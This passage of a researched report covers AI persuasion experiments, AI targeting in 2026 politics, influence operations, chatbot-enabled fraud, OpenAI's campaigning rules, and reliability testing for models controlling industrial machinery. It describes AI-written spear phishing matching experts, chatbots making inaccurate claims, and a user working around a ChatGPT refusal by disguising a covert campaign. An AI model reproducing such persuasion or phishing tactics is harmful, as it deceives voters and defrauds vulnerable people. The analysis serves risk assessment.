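Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. In a study of more than 2,300 Americans, published alongside the British experiments, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of the change remained a month later.

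The effect was larger among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, note that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs moved voters by more than 10 points, perhaps because they had weaker opinions about the measure.

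Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Across the countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stick to facts. Voters might therefore receive worse information from one side's chatbot without anyone intending it.

Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots because participants had agreed to talk about politics, whereas a campaign can show an advertisement to people who would never start such a conversation. Nature Asia (2025) also points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

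The chatbots also adapted their arguments to each participant's stated preferences, so the reported effects can't show how much of the change came from tailoring.

### When tailoring raised donations

Experiments with money test whether messages change what people do. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave each participant a 10-cent bonus and six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Participants could keep the money or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Each set included a generic post, one matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one matched to someone very different.

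In the first study, with 658 participants, matched posts raised no more than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less than matched ones. In the second, with 642 participants, tailoring helped, with matched posts receiving an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The gain of 2.6 percentage points over generic posts is worth about a quarter of a cent.

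The second study reused the AI posts from the first, so better AI tailoring can't explain the change. In the first study, students and graduates with training in behavioral science wrote the human posts for every group. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote new ones for people like themselves and competed for a prize. Their knowledge of their own group may explain the change, but the gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, and chance could also explain why only one study found a gain. Readers in the second study rated the AI's matched and generic posts almost identically for persuasiveness, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

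AI posts raised more than human posts in both studies. This is evidence of persuasion in general, but not of an effect from tailoring.

Mismatched messages matter outside the laboratory because real profiles contain errors. Suppose a correct profile adds 0.43 points, as in the British conversations, and a wrong one subtracts 3.08, the gap between generic and mismatched messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. Tailoring would then do worse than a generic message if more than about 12% of the profiles were wrong. This threshold is only an illustration, because the two numbers come from different kinds of experiment.

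### Chat history and body signals

Demographic facts give little information about an individual, so richer data might make tailoring more effective. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations already have such data. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, a second received a profile of the person based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about the person.

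Participants noticed the personalization, but it had little effect on most outcomes. It didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions from it. After the first day, people using either personalized version were less inclined to follow its advice than people using the ordinary one, though the gap narrowed over the week. The version with memory had nothing stored at first, so its instructions to personalize probably caused the initial reluctance.

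In a less reassuring exploratory result, the number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the chatbot that had memory. If that result holds up, such a chatbot would gather more and more material for tailoring messages, whether or not anyone has found an effective use for it. The experiment tested advice, and nobody had told the chatbot to change participants' minds, so it can't show what a manipulative company could do with the same history.

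In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot data that people can't easily conceal. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. The chatbot received these measurements in half of the conversations. Participants' opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

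The difference is large, but the measurements may not have caused it. Along with them, the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Either the measurements or the instructions led it to ask fewer questions, and 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise. A more assertive style could be persuasive with anyone. The experiment needed a mismatched condition, in which the chatbot received the same instructions but another person's heartbeat.

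Messages can also be tailored using the surrounding conversation. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) supports doing this in replies that challenge hateful posts. Such tailoring is useful for moderators and requires no profile of the reader's politics or personality.

### Do warnings help?

A platform could warn people when a message is tailored to them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to the reader's personality. In three studies, the warnings did not remove the matched advertisements' persuasive advantage. This is consistent with the low rank of warnings in the military standard.

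Attacking the speaker's credibility seems to work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Participants were persuaded less if a short message had first told them that the model was politically biased against them. But these conversations were meant to correct false beliefs. A general warning like this would weaken honest corrections along with propaganda, and a politician could issue one to discredit accurate answers.

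### The effect across a million people

A gain of 0.43 points is small, but a campaign can apply it to many people. Suppose a chatbot holds a nine-minute conversation with each of a million people about one policy. If their opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each point contains 1% of them. Raising everyone's score by 0.43 points would then move 0.43% of them, or 4,300 people, across the midpoint from opposition to support.

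4,300 = 1,000,000 × 0.43 ÷ 100

The confidence interval gives a range of 2,200 to 6,400. The same calculation gives 85,000 for the 8.5 points from a conversation without personal data.

Much of this change fades. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. These figures are for the whole effect, so using them in the calculation means assuming that the part due to tailoring fades at the same rate.

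The people who remain have changed their minds about a policy, but few people choose a candidate because of a single policy. Conversations in the American experiment moved support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points, about 24% to 35% of the 8.5 points for policies, which gives a rough conversion between the two.

| | Added by tailoring | Effect of the conversation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on a policy, immediately | 4,300 | 85,000 |
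| Opinions on a policy, after a month | 1,500 to 1,800 | 31,000 to 36,000 |
| Candidate preferences, after a month | 360 to 640 | 7,000 to 13,000 |

The last row combines different countries, models and questions, so only its order of magnitude is informative. It is probably too high for a presidential election, because fewer voters are near the midpoint than an even spread would imply. It also counts preferences rather than votes, and some of these people will not vote. A few hundred votes per million conversations could decide only an extremely close race.

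Getting a million people to take part would also be difficult. The experiments paid their participants, whereas most voters would ignore an invitation to discuss politics with a chatbot. If one in 100 of the million people accepted, every figure in the table would be a hundredth as large, and tailoring would change about four to six candidate preferences.

For a campaign with little money, reaching many people cheaply matters more than tailoring. A million nine-minute conversations take 150,000 hours, or about 75 people working full time for a year. A national party could afford that without a language model, but a small extremist group could not. With a model, the group would gain the 85,000 from the conversations themselves as well as the 4,300 from tailoring.

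The effects may also be weaker in daily life, where other messages compete for people's attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), a field experiment, found little change after two months of covert persuasion. If that result is typical, the larger figures in the table are too high for most campaigns.

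## Targeting observed in politics, advertising and fraud

Most of the political material that campaigns and governments made with AI in 2025 and 2026 went to large audiences in a single version. Messages tailored to individuals were easier to find in text-message conversations, advertising inside chatbots, and fraud.

### Five steps, and which ones become cheaper

The lender who wants to sell expensive loans to newly unemployed people has to do five things.

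| Step | The lender's task | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect or infer traits | Find out who has lost a job | A lot: it can read posts and messages that people once had to read |
| Sort people | Rank them by how likely they are to borrow | A little: ordinary statistical software already does this cheaply |
| Write variants | Produce a different advertisement for each person | A lot: each extra version costs almost nothing |
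| Deliver | Get the advertisement in front of them | Little for the first message, but a lot if they reply and want a conversation |
| Learn from responses | See which wording sells the most loans | Some: it can summarize written replies as well as count clicks |

Companies already sell these steps to political campaigns. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) lists DonorAtlas, which automatically collects data on possible donors, and BattlegroundAI, which generates advertisements. A vendor's advertisement, Campaigns & Elections' *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26*, offers to tell a veterinarian about funding for animal shelters and someone on a torn-up street about road plans. The advertisement does not establish that the service works.

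Reaching an audience remains the main obstacle. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a review of accounts the company had banned, reports that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them probably mattered more than the text.

### Campaign advertising in the 2026 midterms

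Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the advertisements. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which was therefore below about $63,000. A figure that small suggests few people were looking for such advertisements in 2024, so the true growth was probably smaller.

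Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts AI-generated political advertisements. Researchers included advertisements that carried an AI disclaimer, that news outlets had reported, or that their own staff had flagged and confirmed. They found 33 by May, with about $20 million in spending, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million. They call this an undercount because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and 69% of the advertisements had none. By mid-October, the project had counted 220, and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) put spending at $137 million or more.

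Those October figures average about $620,000 per advertisement, which is too much to spend on a message for one voter, so these were mass advertisements that were cheap to make. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists said they used AI because it was cheap and easy. Deceptive advertisements didn't need tailoring either. Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff, that anyone could watch.

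However, the count can't rule out tailoring. If a campaign made 5,000 versions of an advertisement and spent $20 on each, the researchers would probably miss nearly all of them. The public learned only later that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which openly dismissed data-driven strategy, had made heavy use of voters' social media data through the firm Cambridge Analytica. The most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may likewise not come to light until 2027 or later, according to Schneier on Security.

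### Text-message bots

Campaigns that let a chatbot text with voters give clearer evidence of tailoring. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts sent messages supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. A virtual assistant offered to answer their questions, and over 10,000 people replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

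That is about one person in 100. Based on the rough estimate from the persuasion experiments, a million such invitations would change only about 100 candidate preferences. The number is probably lower, since some of the Wisconsin replies may have been a single word. Taylor won easily, so the bot almost certainly didn't decide the race.

In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, vendors describe bots that record what each voter cares about and use it to shape later messages. One vendor, Vector Political, reported sending 2.5 million texts and holding 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a few of which lasted hours. Vendors benefit from reporting large numbers, and outsiders can't easily check these figures because the clients prefer not to be named.

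The bots have critics within the industry. Josh Justice, who runs a competing service in which people send the texts, thinks campaigns should tell voters immediately when they are talking to a persuasive bot. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive groups, worries that a bot could give false information or that someone could get it to produce something horrific in the candidate's voice.

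Some candidates use texting bots despite their own unease about AI. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). He adopted a texting bot because he wanted voters to feel heard.

### Covert influence operations

In a covert influence operation, people try to sway opinion while hiding who they are. OpenAI publishes reports on operations that used its models, and most of these operations mass-produced content. In one, users in several countries generated batches of comments about the arrest in Argentina of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. Their instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. Typical posts got fewer than ten reactions.

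OpenAI rates the reach of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6. The Rudnev operation was at the low end of Category 4 because some Argentine news sites published its articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. Investigators checked 36 of the institute's articles and found 34 were copies of other people's work. OpenAI placed this operation at the low end of Category 3.

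In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian group that ran a sham think tank in Latin America. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, higher than any it had previously encountered, although the group used AI for persuasion less than the other operations did. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see it producing campaign content.

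OpenAI's February report includes two cases of real targeting, but neither aimed to change political opinions. In the first, accounts that probably originated in China drafted flattering consulting offers to American officials and analysts, basing one offer on screenshots of the recipient's LinkedIn profile. This looked like an attempt to recruit sources, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone answered. In the second, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described efforts to silence individual critics, including by impersonating US officials. The tailoring in this case served to frighten one person, which the persuasion experiments did not measure.

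Foreign governments may be moving toward more selective methods. Senator Mark Warner said AI can help them identify audiences to target, though it was unclear whether anyone was using it that way against the midterms (Drozdiak 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). The best-documented incident late in the campaign was another mass message. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims to users (Council on Foreign Relations, *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*).

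A company can investigate only the operators who use its own models, so all of this evidence leaves out skilled operators who run downloaded models.

### Advertising based on chatbot conversations

Commercial targeting is legal and routine, and chatbots let companies collect the information for it with almost no effort because people volunteer it. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025), Meta announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might see an advertisement for boots.

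OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and may also use past chats. OpenAI promised that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations.

In both systems, the conversation determines who sees an existing advertisement, and the model doesn't need to write anything. The experiments on tailored messages give little guidance about how well this targeting works, because their participants read whatever the researchers assigned them. Showing a boot advertisement to a hiker might raise sales far more than rewording it would, and the hiker might be glad to see it.

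OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, among other sensitive topics. Meta does not use conversations about health, religion, political views, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or union membership to select advertisements. Neither list includes unemployment or debt, which the lender wants to know about. Meta separately limits how lenders in the United States can target their advertisements, so this omission may matter less than it appears to.

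### Personalized fraud

The most direct evidence that personalized messages work comes from fraud, although the experiments are small. Spear phishing is fraud that uses a message written for one particular person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 101 participants and recorded who clicked the link.

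| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Personalized by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and personalized by AI | 54% |
| Personalized by AI with human help | 56% |

AI matched the experts without their labor, which is the most important result for hazard analysis. The effect of personalization is harder to isolate because the ordinary emails differed from the others in quality as well as in how well they fit the recipient, and no group received a well-written generic email from the same model. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rate behind each 54% could easily be anywhere from 35% to 73%.

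In a 2025 test, Reuters and Heiding sent chatbot-written scam emails, aimed at older people in general, to 108 senior volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The lower rate suggests that fluent writing alone doesn't explain the 54%, but the two groups were too different to be sure. A click also doesn't amount to a loss, because the victim still has to hand over a password or money.

Criminal cases show what happens after people respond to a targeted advertisement, though the figures are less reliable. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Its operators bought advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and used both chatbots and human staff. They also had ChatGPT prepare daily reports that listed an estimate of the total they could take from each victim. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or roughly $1,200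 (OpenAI's report gives $12,000, apparently by mistake).

OpenAI estimates that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. A second network posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. It chose targets mainly because they had already been defrauded, and the FBI warned that the scheme especially targeted the elderly.

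In MIT's incident tracker, the share of reported AI incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A language model sorts the reports, which people submit voluntarily, so the rise could partly reflect greater public interest in AI scams.

### The same list, three aims

Suppose three senders obtain the same list of recently widowed people in their seventies, and each uses a model to write to a woman on it.

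The first sells her an overpriced cruise. She loses some money and may be able to cancel. In the 2022 scheme, this is category 4 (a consequential error with no long-term harm), or category 3 if she had to borrow to pay for the cruise.

The second pretends to be her bank and takes her savings of $80,000, which she is too old to earn back. In the military table, this loss would fall in the lowest category because it is under $100,000, but that scale was designed for equipment and fits a household badly. In the 2022 scheme, the theft would be category 3 if it happened to a few people and category 2 if it happened to many.

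The third message tells her that her polling place has moved. If she believes it, she loses her vote and can't get it back after the polls close. If enough people on the list stay home to change the result, the harm also reaches everyone the winner governs. The number of people affected puts this in category 2, though an analyst who counts a stolen election as grave "direct harm" could defend category 1.

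The third kind of harm can occur without tailoring. In 2024, New Hampshire residents received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip the Democratic primary. Every call used the same recording, so a control that checked only for personal data would have missed it.

### OpenAI's decision to stop testing persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed how persuasive its models were before releasing them. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs testing for catastrophic risks, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company had dropped persuasion from the framework and would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

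OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its new criteria. The revised framework covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An anonymous safety researcher at another organization defended the change to Goldman and Kahn, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than risks such as help with a chemical weapon.

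Oren Etzioni, founder of an organization that fights manipulated media, called the decision a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states than to the average adult.

Later evidence weakens the argument from measurement. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear rise in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o. A test before release could have detected that rise, but monitoring for rule violations could not. The argument from severity is stronger. Changing someone's opinion is not in itself a harm, and no experiment has linked a shift of a few points on an opinion scale to losses as large as OpenAI's framework requires. This supports leaving persuasion out of a framework for catastrophes,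 but OpenAI could still have run the tests and published the scores.

### What the campaigning rule permits

The rule is especially important because there is no test before release. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions apply to everyone, including people with no official role in a campaign.

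| Activity | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Summarizing polls and public records; analyzing trends | Inferring individuals' sensitive traits, under a related rule |
| Sorting | Organizing data for budgets and operations | Deciding which voter or donor should get which message |
| Writing | Drafting speeches, scripts and slogans for a person to deliver | Writing emails, texts, posts or advertisements for distribution at scale |
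| Delivery | Planning the logistics of events | Running robocalls, public chatbots or automated outreach |

Human review does not make a personalized mailing acceptable. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt, while letting campaigns save effort on administrative work.

The ban on mass production is probably more valuable than the ban on tailoring, because tailoring added little in the experiments. But the ban on mass production is hard to enforce. OpenAI permits a candidate's speech, but the same paragraphs become a violation when an aide pastes them into 50,000 emails, which OpenAI can't see. The definition also leaves out the lender, because its advertisement doesn't support a candidate.

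The rule prohibits products like the Wisconsin texting bot, but a vendor can build one on another company's model or on an open one. OpenAI's February report gives an example of the rule's limits. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

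## Engineering arguments, simulations and incidents in safety-critical systems

A language model in a safety-critical system can open a valve or start a machine before anyone reads its output. Engineers have to show that software in such systems rarely fails dangerously, which is much harder to do for a language model than for ordinary software.

### Four routes into a safety-critical system

| Role of the model | Example | What can still prevent harm |
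|---|---|---|
| Helping to design or code the system | It writes part of a pump controller's software | Reviews and tests before the software runs |
| Advising the operator | It recommends a pump speed to a technician | The technician's judgment and the plant's interlocks |
| Controlling the system | It sets the pump speed itself | The interlocks |
| Helping an outsider build a system | It writes software for an armed group's weapon | The seller's monitoring, and the group's lack of materials or skill |

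An interlock is a device or rule that blocks an unsafe action, such as starting a machine while its guard is open.

When a language model writes a controller's code, engineers can review the code, run it through analysis tools and test it in advance, and it stays the same until someone changes it. A model that acts as the controller itself, however, produces new output every time. Khlaaf points out that many techniques used to build confidence in ordinary software, such as static analysis and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), do not apply to machine-learning models.

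Checks on code still depend on people. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that developers who trust a model too much may miss safety details they would have noticed when working by hand, a problem they call "falling asleep at the wheel".

### The hazard rated 1E

The one safety-critical row in their published sample table covers the hazard that malicious states or political groups could build dangerous systems more easily. The trigger is that someone describes an aerospace or weapons system in general terms and Codex successfully writes some of the software. The severity is 1 because people could die. The probability is E ("improbable") because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks.

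The row's two controls are rate limiting, which caps the number of requests, and limits on generating nested and helper functions, the small routines that larger programs rely on. In the capability tests, Codex struggled with problems that spanned several modules, but it sometimes wrote simple helper functions. The researchers saw this as a possible early sign of an ability to build larger systems. With both controls in place, they rated the hazard 3E.

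This change does not affect the decision, because 1E and 3E are both acceptable with management review. It would matter only if the probability rose.

| Probability | Severity 1 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| E, improbable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
| D, remote | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| C, occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable |

Khlaaf and colleagues expected that the risk might increase as the model advanced. Their reason for the E rating no longer holds, because coding agents in 2026 write and revise programs that span many modules. According to *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026), researchers have also used language models to generate programs for industrial controllers.

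To build a missile, an armed group would still need materials, a workshop and somewhere to test. These obstacles might justify a D or even an E, but the row's only argument was a limit on the model, so the rating now has to be changed or justified another way. At 1D, upper management would have to decide whether to accept the risk, and at 1C the company would have to stop operations.

The drop in severity from 1 to 3 is hard to defend. A cap on requests slows a project and lowers its probability of success, but a finished weapon would be just as deadly. To reach category 3, the worst plausible outcome would have to be injuries to a few people, with no deaths.

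The best defense is that the controls might restrict users to small fragments of code, making anything they built less powerful. This is more plausible for the limit on helper functions than for the cap on requests. Even so, a weapon that kills one person belongs in category 1, and a fragment might be the one part a group was missing. In the other two sample rows, the controls lower only the probability, and doing the same here would have left the rating at 1E.

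### Failure targets and the 3/p rule

For the other three roles, engineers already have numerical targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies to safety functions, actions that prevent accidents, such as shutting down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one target for functions that run only in an emergency and another for functions that run continuously.

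Railways use the same hourly bands. In the Copenhagen Metro, for example, speed control is SIL 4, the strictest level, and the train doors are SIL 3, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper also reports that railways do not currently use AI to detect obstacles on the track where lives depend on it. Aviation is stricter, with a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

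One way to show that software meets a target is to test it many times without a failure. Suppose each test has the same chance *p* of a dangerous failure, and the tests are independent. The chance that all *n* tests succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, an engineer needs a run of successes so long that software with a failure rate of *p* would produce it at most 5% of the time:

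(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the minimum *n* is about 3/*p*. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the exact minimum is 2,995 tests.

Supporting a failure rate of *p* takes 3/*p* successful tests at 95% confidence and 4.61/*p* at 99%, which is why *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives 4.61 million successful tests as the evidence for a failure rate of one in a million. If one test fails, the number needed for 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/*p*.

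| Level | Failures per emergency, upper limit | Failure-free tests needed | Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

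The years are for a single machine, and a fleet of 1,000 would need a thousandth of the time.

The rule also affects the row rated 1E. On the military bands, E means less than one in a million, so establishing that rating by testing would take about three million trials. The letter makes the researchers' 2022 judgment look more precise than it was.

### Two accidents that followed a good record

Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, illustrate the rule with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had run for roughly 50,000 hours without an accident before the first overdose, which is only a sixth of the hours the standard requires for SIL 1.

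One of the Therac-25's faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the machine's early record came from slower users. The machine became more dangerous as they gained skill.

The second accident happened in 1996, on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. The rocket reused guidance software that had worked in Ariane 4, and engineers had tested the software less because of that record. Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a number too large for the software to handle, and the flight failed.

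Both accidents involved conventional software, but their lesson also applies to language models. When a seller cites millions of successful conversations, the customer should ask whether the users in those conversations behaved like its own and whether the model was doing the same job.

### A language model in a control loop

Suppose a language model sets the speed of a pump at a water plant once a minute. To meet even the SIL 1 target for continuous operation, it would have to make 18 million decisions over 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

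In a simulated plant, 1,000 copies of the model, each making one decision a second, would reach that number in five hours. It is harder to show that the simulated decisions are good evidence about the real plant. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes the assumptions behind such a test, most of which are hard to satisfy with a language model.

- The tests must resemble actual use, including how often each situation occurs. A simulator built from last year's records may contain no floods.
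- Whoever or whatever judges the results must recognize a dangerous decision. If another language model is the judge, the two may share a blind spot.
- The tests must be independent. Ten thousand decisions during one simulated storm provide much less information than the same number from different days.
- The model must stay the same. Schäbe and Braband point out that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix, so the count starts again. Sellers of language models update them often.

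Another problem is that a language model may respond differently when the wording of a prompt changes slightly, or even when it contains an extra space. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt moved the accuracy of one Llama model by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is old, and newer ones may be steadier, but a test with one standard wording can't show how steady they are.

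Khlaaf raises a more basic objection to counting failures, which is that software faults are part of the design, unlike wear in a pump. Developers of ordinary safety software usually meet a SIL by following methods of design and checking that are more rigorous at higher levels, and equivalent methods for machine-learning models don't yet exist or are still in development. Schäbe and Braband answer the general objection by arguing that a permanent fault can still cause failures at random times, because the situations that trigger it arise at random. Their argument justifies counting failures only if the system and its surroundings stay the same.

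Red teaming doesn't solve this problem, because testers look for failures where they expect to find them. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Testers can choose difficult cases and still estimate the failure rate, but only if they know how common each kind of case is in real use.

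### Interlocks as a limit on harm

A plant's owner can reply that the model doesn't need to be reliable if something else prevents the accident. With an independent interlock, the calculation becomes:

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × chance that the interlock fails to stop one

If the model issues a dangerous command once a year and a SIL 3 interlock fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies, accidents should average at most one in 1,000 years. If dangerous commands are more frequent, the standard applies its hourly target to the interlock instead, which allows a SIL 3 interlock at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years. The accident rate can't be much higher than that failure rate, however bad the model is.

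This is the strongest argument for allowing language models near dangerous machinery, and engineers already apply it to human operators, who also make mistakes. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes a general method for combining test results from separate components into a cautious estimate of the whole system's reliability, so engineers don't always have to test everything together.

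The argument requires the interlock to be independent, so the model must not be able to change the interlock's settings or supply the readings it relies on. The interlock should also act on the machine itself, because errors can arise in the software between the model and the machine. Khlaaf cites a case in which a numerical error in such software caused uncontrolled acceleration. A filter that checked only the model's text would not have detected that error.

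An interlock also covers only the hazards someone has thought of and written as a rule. A limit on tank pressure won't prevent a model from sending the wrong chemical to a customer. Frequent shutdowns cost money, so an owner who relies on the interlock still has a reason to want a better model.

### A test of commands to industrial controllers

Taukoor and colleagues tested whether language models can do the interlock's job. Their example is a typed command to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute. The same command is safe if nothing blocks the beam of light guarding the machine, but if someone has reached through the beam, the machine must stay still.

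No model, however capable, can distinguish the two situations from the words alone, so one that always gives the same answer will be wrong in one of them. Guessing doesn't help, because it also gets one of the two right on average. This also limits what the seller of an API can do, since a content filter that reads only the request can't detect whether someone's hand is in the machine.

The researchers wrote 15 such pairs for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. They tested four small models that anyone can download, giving them first the commands alone, then the commands with the safety rules, and finally the commands with the rules and the machine's current state. A model passed a pair only if it allowed the safe command and denied the unsafe one. The full test had 50 cases, and the error counts in the last two columns are derived from the published percentages.

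| Model | Pairs correct with rules only | Pairs correct with rules and state | Unsafe commands allowed, of 33 | Safe commands blocked, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The error counts are for tests with rules and state. Llama allowed only one unsafe command because it denied almost everything, which would make the plant impossible to run. Mistral 7B allowed most of the unsafe commands even though it had all the information it needed.

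A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. The comparison favors the program, because the same rules defined the correct answers. Still, the result gives engineers little reason to use a language model to apply a rule they can write down.

Today's leading models would probably score higher, but a perfect score on 50 cases would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The cases also don't reflect how often each situation occurs in a real plant, and the researchers never sent a command to a real or simulated machine.

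Taukoor and colleagues cite an existing system that uses a language model to change settings on a spray-coating machine. Its design has no safety check between the model and the controller, though its developers note that one could be added.

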